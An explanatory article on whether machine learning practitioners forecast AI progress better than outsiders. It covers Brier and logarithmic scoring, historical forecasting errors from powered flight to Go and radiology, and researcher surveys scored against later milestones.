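# Do machine learning practitioners forecast AI progress better than outsiders?

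## Who is forecasting, and how a forecast is scored

Machine learning practitioners design, train or evaluate machine learning models for a living. These models, which learn a task from data instead of following hand-written rules, are the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Journalists, officials and investors often ask practitioners what AI will be able to do next, assuming that the people who build a system can best foresee its future. Economists, philosophers, professional forecasters and members of the public also forecast AI progress. Enough of these forecasts have now come due to compare how accurate each group was.

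The answer matters to anyone who must act on a forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise government agencies to write contingency plans for several possible AI futures, and warn that the forecasting methods behind such plans are immature. They also note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. An agency that decided to trust practitioners would therefore still have to choose which ones.

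Knowing a subject well does not guarantee skill at predicting it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted political outcomes worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. The paper suggests that AI researchers might do better, because long-run progress in technical fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and they could exploit similar regularities in their own field. But if progress follows a regular curve, anyone with the data can extend it, whether or not they have trained a model, so this regularity may give practitioners little advantage over outsiders.

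### The forecasters

A theorist forecasts AI from general arguments, such as those about the economics of computing or the nature of intelligence, and does not build models. An outsider is someone who does not work in machine learning at all, such as a professional forecaster, an academic from another field or a member of the public.

Some outsiders are superforecasters, people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the label to people who finished in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They are skilled at weighing evidence and stating probabilities, but may know little about AI when they start.

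"Domain expert" is a looser term. Each study applies it to participants recruited for their subject knowledge, who may or may not be practitioners. The panel of Murphy and colleagues counts economists and policy professionals as experts alongside computer scientists and industry staff, and more of its early participants came from policy than from computer science. It is reasonable to ask an economist who studies AI's effect on wages about that effect. But when a newspaper reports what "AI experts" on such a panel expect, readers may wrongly assume that the experts are all engineers, and the panel's overall accuracy does not establish how well engineers forecast.

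An alternative to all these people's forecasts is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. The only expertise it requires is in choosing what to measure and which curve to fit.

### Scores, real work and adoption

Many AI forecasts concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. FrontierMath, for example, consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Benchmarks suit forecasting because they yield a number that anyone can look up. But a benchmark saturates when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes one system from another. Murphy and colleagues set that point at 90% or more for FrontierMath. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

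A high test score can overstate a model's ability, because test questions can leak into its training data and developers can tune it to the test. Even without these problems, the score covers only the tasks in the test, which usually have clear instructions and checkable answers, unlike much paid work. A system that can do a job may still go unused for years because of its price, the law, or the time firms need to reorganise around it.

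Forecasts often conflate benchmark scores, capabilities in real work, and adoption, but a forecaster could be right about benchmarks and badly wrong about adoption. Murphy and colleagues ask their panel about all three. Their benchmark question is what score AI will reach on FrontierMath by 2030. Their capability question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that mathematicians singled out in 2000. Their adoption question is what share of working hours in the United States people will spend with the help of generative AI.

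Forecasters sometimes expect a very long delay between AI becoming capable of work and being adopted to do it. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of the questions may explain part of that gap, but reporting either date alone as "when AI will match humans" omits most of what the respondents said.

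### Turning a probability into a score

A forecaster who is unsure of an outcome can state a probability, and a scoring rule combines that probability with what happened to produce a number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the best-known rule while working on rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Write 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and these outcomes:

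Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, f is the probability stated for each one and o is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version counts the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scores are twice as large.

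In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Domain experts in a 2022 tournament had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. Rounded to 9% and 2%, these forecasts receive the penalties in the table under the Brier score and the logarithmic score, another common rule.

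| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.83 | 0.008 | 2.41 | 0.094 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.020 |

If the event happens, both people do badly on the Brier score, and only 0.13 separates them, although one thought the event four and a half times as likely as the other did. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, with the sign reversed so that lower is again better. It puts the two people 1.50 apart. The gaps differ because the logarithmic score depends on the ratio between two forecasts and the Brier score on the plain difference, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains. Lowering a forecast from 2% to 0.2% adds less than 0.04 to the Brier penalty if the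 event happens, but 2.3 to the logarithmic penalty. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

The choice of scoring rule can even change which forecaster wins. Suppose the same two people give 9% and 2% to each of twenty events, of which exactly one happens. Their average Brier scores are 0.0491 and 0.0484, a narrow win for the person who said 2%. Their average logarithmic penalties are 0.210 and 0.215, so the person who said 9% wins. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event whose true chance is 10%. On average, a forecast of zero earns a better Brier score than a forecast of 25%, even though zero rules out something that happens one time in ten. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters.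 That difference often matters with AI, where the surprises have tended to be events that many people thought very unlikely. The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single rash answer can outweigh a long and otherwise good record.

Statisticians call both rules proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a proper rule as one under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 9% chance of happening expects a Brier penalty of 0.082 for answering 9% and 0.087 for answering 2%. A rule that used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, would not be proper. The same person would expect a penalty of 0.16 for answering 9% and only 0.09 for answering zero.

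A Brier score combines two qualities: calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about nine in ten of the things they call 90% likely occur. The 85 rain forecasts that Brier reports were poorly calibrated, since it rained only about half the time when the forecasters put the chance at 80% or more. Where it rains on three days in ten, a person who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the forecast is the same on wet days and dry ones. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that the Brier score equals the unavoidable uncertainty of the events, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for sorting likely events from unlikely ones.

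### What a fair comparison needs

Studies usually summarise a group by its median forecast, the middle one. If five people give 2%, 5%, 9%, 20% and 60%, the median is 9%, and it would stay at 9% if the last person said 99%. Pooling forecasts also tends to improve accuracy. MacKay notes that under a proper rule of this kind, a group's average forecast always scores at least as well as its members do on average, and medians usually bring a similar gain in practice. Comparing the median of fifty superforecasters with one engineer's forecast therefore favours the superforecasters, even if they are individually no more skilled than the engineer.

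Both sides must also answer the same question. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some things are easier to predict than others. Someone who says 10% every day in a town where it rains one day in ten will score about 0.09. Someone who says 50% every day in a town where it rains every other day will score 0.25, although neither forecaster has shown any skill.

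Small changes in wording also affect forecasts. Levermore (2023), who checked a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers against later events, gives the example of an AI that can write a top-forty song. When asked how long it would take for this to have a 50% chance of happening, researchers gave a median of 10 years. When asked instead for the chance of it happening within 10 years, they gave a median of 27.5%. If one study had asked practitioners the first question and another had asked outsiders the second, practitioners would have seemed to expect much faster progress only because of the phrasing.

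The forecasts should be made on the same date, since a person who answers a year later has seen another year of results. The forecasters should also have the same information and ideally put in similar effort, which is hard to arrange. Murphy and colleagues give everyone on their panel background figures, but the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. If superforecasters are more accurate on such a panel, some of their lead may come from the extra time they spent.

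Someone other than the forecasters has to decide what happened, using rules fixed in advance. Vague rules can make this hard even for a neutral judge. Researchers in the 2016 survey forecast when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that a well-funded laboratory could manage them within a year if it chose to. Levermore could check only what laboratories had publicly done, and counted 10 of 32 milestones as met, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. The same forecasts could score as good or mediocre depending on which count in that range is right. The survey also had no matching group of outsiders, so it could not show whether researchers forecast better.

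Differences in score can also be due to luck. MacKay won a University of York contest to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, and calculates that the winning margin of 0.002 was far too small to count as evidence of skill. If two people's probabilities typically differ by 0.1, a gap of more than 0.02 in their average Brier scores over 100 questions would be hard to attribute to chance. With ten questions, the gap would have to exceed about 0.06. These figures assume that the questions are independent, but AI questions rarely are. One unexpectedly strong model can settle several benchmark questions at once, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

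### The baselines

Beating another person proves little if both did worse than a rule of thumb would have. In Brier's example of ten daily rain forecasts, it rained on three of the days. A person who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on today's scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.095. Meteorologists express this comparison as a skill score, which is 0 for a forecaster who matches the baseline, 1 for a perfect one and negative for one who does worse. Brier's ten forecasts have a skill score of about 0.55.

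The two natural baselines for AI forecasts are "no change" and "the trend continues". Under "no change", next year's figure equals this year's, and an event that has never happened still doesn't happen. If the best score on a benchmark was 40% last year and is 50% now, "no change" gives 50% for next year and a straight-line trend gives 60%. The straight line would pass 100% after five years, which is impossible, so a longer forecast needs a curve that flattens near the top. Whoever sets the baseline should choose that curve before the results are known.

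Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and domain experts, did not beat either of these simple rules across all the questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, such as the spread of green technology. AI benchmark scores have changed quickly, so on those questions "no change" should be easy to beat and the trend line harder.

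## Engineers who misjudged their own field, from flight to Go

People who doubt that those who build a technology can forecast its progress well often cite famous engineers and scientists who were badly wrong about their own work. Five of the best-known cases concern powered flight, atomic energy, computer chess, Go and radiology. Only the Go and radiology cases involve people who worked on machine learning, but all five bear on whether building something helps a person predict when it will work. Several of the forecasts have been misquoted, so the wording and date of each one matter.

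### Powered flight

In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Ohio, were testing gliders as a step towards a powered aeroplane. That summer's glider produced much less lift than published figures had led them to expect, and Wilbur later recalled telling his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. He told the story as a joke against himself in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. Aviation Quotations, a collection of sayings about flight, traces the remark to that speech. Versions differ slightly in wording, and none was recorded in 1901.

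Wilbur Wright had been more hopeful in May 1900, when he wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that he had for some years been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, on Today in Science History, cites the letter to the brothers' published papers. The fifty-year figure may therefore reflect a bad season more than a settled view. On 17 December 1903 the brothers made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. By October 1905, according to American Heritage, they had a practical aircraft that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour.

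Prominent outsiders did worse than Wilbur Wright, whose own estimate was much too long. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* says the physicist Lord Kelvin declared in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, but it gives no source. Kelvin's 1896 letter to Baden Baden-Powell, secretary of the Aeronautical Society, is better evidence. In it he said he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning. A 1903 New York Times editorial predicted that flight would take one million to ten million years. The editorial was mocking a failed machine and shouldn't be scored as a serious estimate, but it fits the general mood. Orville later recalled, as Air & Space's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* reports, that scarcely anyone believed in flight until they had seen it.

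### Atomic energy

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, directed the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with a proton beam in 1932. In a speech in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Rutherford dismissed the idea of using such reactions for power. According to the next day's Times, as quoted by Today in Science History, he called the energy "a very poor kind of thing" and said that anyone who expected a source of power from "these atoms" was "talking moonshine". Other reports differ, and Nature's version was "the merest moonshine", according to the physics blog Backreaction (2011). A wire report in the Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), gave the remark as a much stronger claim, that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

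In context, Rutherford had a sound argument. When a proton hit a lithium nucleus, the reaction released many times the energy the proton carried. But nuclei are tiny and repel protons, so almost every proton in the beam missed, and the apparatus consumed far more energy than it released. Backreaction compares the scheme to making antimatter at a particle accelerator to fuel an engine. *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper report from September 1923, already describes Rutherford as doubting that anyone could tame the atom. He did think the energy in the atom was considerable, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

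Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany and had no laboratory, read about the speech in The Times and looked for a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before, carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the number could double at each step, reaching about 10²⁴ after 80 doublings, without a beam to supply the energy. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934, but he did not know which element would work. In December 1938, after years of unsuccessful searching, he told the British Admiralty that the patent no longer seemed worth keeping. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium.

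Enrico Fermi had the hands-on experience that Szilard lacked. He had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and split it without realising. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but few physicists took her seriously. Early in 1939, at Columbia University, Szilard urged Fermi to treat a chain reaction as a real danger. Fermi called it a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard turned out to be right, but the only detailed account of the exchange is his own, published after his death.

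Fermi then led the construction of the first reactor, which sustained a chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A reactor in Idaho generated electricity in 1951, eighteen years after Rutherford's speech. Fermi's ten per cent would receive a Brier penalty of 0.81, but one outcome is weak evidence that it was a mistake. Rutherford's remark was accurate about proton beams but misleading about atomic power in general. Szilard considered a different mechanism and had the physics training to see why it might work. He was an outsider only in the sense that he was not running the experiments.

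### Computer chess

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs, including one that proved theorems in logic and another that played chess. These programs followed hand-written rules, so the two men were AI builders but not machine learning practitioners. On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He predicted that within ten years a digital computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also predicted that, in the same period, critics would accept computer-written music as having considerable aesthetic value and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In the "visible future", which he did not date, he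 expected computers to handle the same range of problems as the human mind (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020).

In 1968, the deadline for the chess forecast, the strongest programs still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an anonymous catalogue of AI forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, about thirty years later, in 1997. Winning one match did not make it the stronger player overall, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* finds that the highest program rating passed the highest human rating only in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 against Kasparov's 2851.

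Some people who knew chess were sceptical at the time. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess". He misremembered the speech as taking place in 1956, a year early, so his recollection is weaker evidence than a written objection from the time.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI that later grew into the book *What Computers Can't Do*. According to the London Review of Books (2016), he argued that computers programmed to manipulate symbols would never complete tasks that require intelligence. He thought human chess players focus on the promising part of the board without listing the alternatives, and he doubted that a program following explicit rules could do the same. AI researchers disliked the argument, but decades of disappointing progress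 persuaded many people that he was right.

Dreyfus was wrong about chess, and a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology beat him in 1967. He maintained that he had only been describing the programs of the day. But his broader argument gave no reason to expect Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second rather than imitating human intuition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that people had once supposed, perhaps not unreasonably, that grandmaster chess would require a high degree of general intelligence. Simon and Newell expected a chess champion soon and broad machine intelligence not long after, while Dreyfus expected neither. Deep Blue reached champion level through fast search, without broad intelligence.

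Whether Dreyfus or Simon and Newell forecast better depends on the period. Someone who took Dreyfus's advice and bet against a computer chess champion would have won any bet due before 1997 and lost any bet due later. Simon and Newell were wrong, but their forecast was easier to check than Dreyfus's "never" because it named a date.

### Go

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 by 19 grid of lines to surround territory. Strong amateurs hold dan grades, which rise with skill, and professionals have a separate scale from 1-dan to 9-dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones, called a handicap, and the number needed for an even contest is a convenient measure of the gap between two players.

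Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, wrote Crazy Stone, one of the best Go programs of its time. In March 2014 it beat Norimoto Yoda, a leading Japanese professional, after receiving a four-stone handicap. Coulom told Wired that a win without a handicap was maybe ten years away, and added that he did not like making predictions. Other Go programmers were also cautious. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, reported that progress had slowed over the previous few years. They believed programs would "eventually" match human grandmasters, but gave no date.

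The wait was about two years. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It then beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, according to course notes from the University of Alberta. DeepMind's paper on the Fan Hui match, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described the win as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". That wording sounds like a consensus and makes ten years the minimum, whereas Coulom had offered only his own hedged guess of "maybe ten years".

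People who built game-playing programs had no such consensus. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, recalls asking Michael Bowling a year earlier when Go programs would become superhuman. Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, said it would take five years at most. Brundage, then a doctoral student who studied AI policy, had also said before the result that Coulom was too pessimistic. He calls the claims of a long wait "cherry-picked".

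Go players seem to have agreed with Coulom. Lisy (2016), in *AI technologies hit the Go World* for the European Go Federation, wrote that most people had expected a computer to beat a professional five to ten years later than it did. But some outsiders correctly predicted that it would happen soon. In December 2014 MIT Technology Review reported that human mastery of Go was "about to fall" (*Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level*, American Go E-Journal, 2014). The report was about a neural network that Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, two researchers in Edinburgh, had trained on expert games to predict the next move. The economist Arnold Kling responded in *How Computers Might Conquer the Game of Go* that he had proposed a very similar strategy six months earlier. The magazine's report, however, drew on a result that did not exist when Coulom spoke in the spring.

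### What the trend in Go predicted

Programmers had been plotting the strength of Go programs for years, so Coulom's guess can be compared with a fitted line. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage counts this as one year off.

Extrapolating from the ranks of Zen, a leading program, on a popular Go server gives the same year. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists Zen at 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012, a gain of four grades in three years. Comparing Zen with the best humans requires converting professional grades into amateur ones. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a professional grade as a third of a stone, which makes a top professional equal to an amateur 9-dan. Zen was four grades short of that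 in 2012 and, at that rate, would have closed the gap in 2015.

Bostrom reached a much later date from similar data. He put Zen at 6-dan in fast games in 2012, improving by about one dan a year, and concluded that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. On the conversion above, the gap was only three grades, or three years. It becomes ten steps, or a decade, if each professional grade counts as a full step, with one step to amateur 7-dan and nine more through the professional grades. The choice of scale moved the forecast by seven years, although the assumed rates of improvement were almost the same.

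In 2014, Coulom could have based a forecast on the Yoda game, in which Crazy Stone had a four-stone handicap. That handicap is worth three and a half stones according to computer-go.info, so Crazy Stone was roughly that far behind a top professional. At the long-run trend of one stone a year, it would have caught up in late 2017. If the recent slowdown had halved that rate, it would have caught up in 2021. Coulom's forecast of ten years implied a rate of only about a third of a stone a year.

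| Forecast or calculation | Rate assumed | Program matches a top professional |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita, from data to 2011 | Trend to 2011 | 2015 |
| Zen's server ranks, 2009–2012 | 1.3 grades a year | 2015 |
| Bostrom, from 2012 | 1 dan a year | About 2022 |
| Yoda game, long-run rate | 1 stone a year | Late 2017 |
| Yoda game, half that rate | 0.5 stones a year | 2021 |
| Coulom, 2014 | None stated | About 2024 |
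| What happened | | 2016 (Lee Sedol) or 2017 (Ke Jie) |

The data behind these trend lines are rough. The matches that computer-go.info plots were played on hardware ranging from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, and the human ranks come from several rating systems that do not match. Even so, most versions of the trend were more accurate than Coulom's estimate, and the version that used only the Yoda game and the usual rate was off by no more than two years.

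People still dispute whether AlphaGo followed the trend or broke it. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who writes about the dangers of AI, arguing that AlphaGo involved little new technique "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Brundage answers that much of the jump came from hardware and effort. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project, whereas one or two people typically wrote a Go program. DeepMind's own tests also showed that extra computing power alone could lift AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. By the figures above, programs gained three and a half stones between March 2014 and March 2016, nearly twice the usual rate. That is a clear acceleration, but a forecast based on the trend would have been only a year and a half too late.

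Brundage also made a testable forecast the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol began. He extended DeepMind's curve of playing strength against hardware to account for the match's longer thinking time. The extended curve reached roughly Lee's level, and he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. Coulom had been forecasting the progress of small teams with modest machines, and could not know, as DeepMind's engineers did, what a large company was about to spend. Practitioners in early 2016 therefore differed greatly in what they knew about computer Go.

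### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and in 2012 he and two of his students used them to transform image recognition. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives only the five-year figure. The New Republic's longer quotation adds "It might be 10 years", which extends the forecast to 2026. According to The Decoder, Hinton also compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down.

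He predicted that software would read scans better than doctors. His advice to stop training radiologists also implied that hospitals would need fewer of them. In the United States, a medical graduate takes about five years to qualify as a radiologist, so a hospital that had followed the advice in 2016 would have begun running short of new radiologists around 2021.

The employment forecast was wrong. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The same article cites an American College of Radiology forecast that the national supply will grow by 26% over the next thirty years. Mayo is only one hospital, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also reports growing demand for radiologists and an average salary of $571,000 for 2025. Eight years after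 the speech, an article in The New Republic described the worst shortage of radiologists in history, with some centres months behind. Its writer, who works in the field, knew a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

Those figures don't show whether the capability forecast was right. Hospitals might keep hiring even if software read most scans better than people, because radiologists have other duties and faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans. The Star describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist who has kept her job while using an AI tool she helped develop, which saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image she examines.

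Hinton conceded part of this in May 2025, saying that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He now expects AI and a radiologist together to interpret most medical images, and radiologists to become much more efficient. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't support his advice about training.

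Joshua Gans, an economist, was in the audience in 2016 and found the argument compelling at the time. *Prediction Machines*, the book he then wrote with two colleagues, was more careful, listing five roles that humans would keep in medical imaging for at least the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine when other information called for it. The economists knew less than Hinton about neural networks, but they asked which of the job's tasks a better image reader would take over, and that question mattered more for forecasting employment.

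### Errors in both directions

The engineers in the five cases did not all err in the same direction. The ratio of the predicted wait to the actual one is a useful way to compare their errors, because a two-year error matters more in a two-year forecast than in a fifty-year one.

| Forecast | Stated wait | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: human flight | 50 years | About 2 years | 25 times too long |
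| Rutherford, 1933: power from the atom | No date; dismissed the idea | 18 years to first electricity | Too pessimistic |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 10 years | About 40 years | 4 times too short |
| Coulom, 2014: Go without a handicap | About 10 years | About 2 years | 5 times too long |
| Hinton, 2016: no need for new radiologists | 5 to 10 years | Still growing demand after 10 years | Too short |

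Wright, Rutherford and Coulom each expected a breakthrough to come later than it did, while Hinton expected a breakthrough to affect employment earlier than it did. These cases might suggest that engineers expect breakthroughs too late and adoption too early, since a breakthrough can come from one new idea while adoption depends on many things engineers seldom deal with.

The chess case does not fit the pattern, because Simon and Newell expected a capability far sooner than it arrived. Aviation is an exception on adoption. In a 1923 radio message quoted by Today in Science History, Orville Wright said that in 1903 the brothers could not have imagined thousands of aeroplanes fighting in the air within fifteen years. They had not foreseen the demand that the First World War would create. With so few cases and at least two exceptions, the pattern is a hypothesis to test on larger sets of forecasts.

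### The forecasts nobody repeats

People still tell these stories because they are striking. A correct prediction in 1901 that flight was two or three years away would make a much duller story. We therefore can't use a collection of famous mistakes to judge how often engineers are wrong.

A little arithmetic shows how severe the problem is. Let e be the share of engineers' forecasts that are wrong, and suppose people are k times as likely to repeat a wrong forecast as a right one. The share of mistakes among the forecasts that people repeat is then:

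ek / (ek + 1 − e)

Suppose a mistaken forecast is 50 times as likely to be repeated as a correct one. If engineers are wrong half the time, 98% of the repeated forecasts will be mistakes. If they are wrong only one time in ten, 85% will still be mistakes. In twenty such anecdotes, a reader would expect to find one or no correct forecasts in the first case and about three in the second, and could easily fail to tell the two cases apart. The ratio of 50 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the real one, so the anecdotes cannot be corrected for it.

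The choice of outsider is just as selective. Szilard appears in the atomic story because he was right. Many people in the 1920s and 1930s hoped for limitless atomic power with no mechanism in mind, and Rutherford was partly answering them. A writer could defend engineers by comparing Wilbur Wright with Kelvin, or attack them by comparing Rutherford with Szilard.

Most of the statements were not careful forecasts either. One was a private remark to a brother, and another was an answer to a reporter after a match. Simon was addressing a banquet, and Hinton was trying to persuade an audience. Only Fermi gave a probability, and it was reported second-hand. People who retell these statements also tend to leave out the qualifications, such as Coulom's reluctance to predict, the second half of Hinton's range, or the limits of the experiment Rutherford had in mind.

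Four forecasts for Go put the builders of game-playing programs much closer to the truth than Coulom's famous estimate does alone. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the engineers behind Deep Blue, predicted a champion-level Go machine within ten years. AlphaGo met that deadline, although it relied heavily on neural networks and Hsu had expected mainly brute-force search. Yamashita's line pointed to 2015, Bowling's limit was about 2020 and Coulom's guess was about 2024. Taking Hsu's limit as 2017, the median of the four is between 2018 and 2019, two or three years after the win over Lee Sedol. Hsu and Bowling were giving latest dates, so their best guesses were presumably earlier. The four forecasts date from different years, and they are not a fair sample because they are only the ones that happened to be published. The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers cannot settle how well the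 field forecast AlphaGo's win, because its Go question came afterwards and concerned a program that learns from no more games than a human plays.

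## Surveys of machine learning researchers since 2016

Surveys avoid the worst weakness of famous quotations because they record the forecasts of hundreds of people before anyone knows which of them will be right. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series, asking AI researchers four times when machines will reach various levels of ability. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The 2024 survey took place in December, but its results came out only in September 2026.

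### Who answered

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences, and 21% replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In 2023 it invited researchers from six venues instead of two. Its *FAQ* describes the surveys as otherwise very similar, with a few added questions.

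*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019. The team contacted researchers who had published at the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, and recontacted people who had answered in 2016 to see whether they had changed their minds.

Nearly all of these authors work as machine learning researchers or are training to, so they count as practitioners. But a conference paper may be about a mathematical proof or a small model, and many respondents had probably never worked on the largest systems. Like the first survey, the later ones had no matching group of outsiders.

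Most of the people invited did not reply. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that the response rate for 2023 was only 15% and that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks may have ignored the invitation, but acknowledged that the organisers had tried to limit this problem. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that the surveys attract people who are unusually optimistic about the field's potential. Either bias could distort a single survey, but it would matter less when comparing two surveys if it stayed about the same size.

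### Scoring 32 milestones

The 2016 survey covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling book. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could achieve it within a year.

Levermore scored the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed one year for a laboratory to do the work, so he compared the forecasts for five and a half years with what laboratories had publicly achieved. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones by then, and he judged that ten had happened. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21.

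Levermore had no outsiders' forecasts to score, so he compared the researchers' forecasts with altered versions of them. In some versions he moved every date later or earlier by the same factor, and in others he shuffled the dates at random among the tasks. All the altered versions did worse. He concluded that the researchers had done a fairly good job, and that people should trust their unresolved forecasts slightly more as a result.

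The table gives Levermore's scores beside a recalculation from the same median answers. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability. If the median answers for a task were 10% at five years and 50% at ten, he counted the forecast for any date in between as 10%. The recalculation instead assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between stated dates.

| Forecast | Levermore's rounding | Straight lines between dates |
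|---|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Researchers' actual answers | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |
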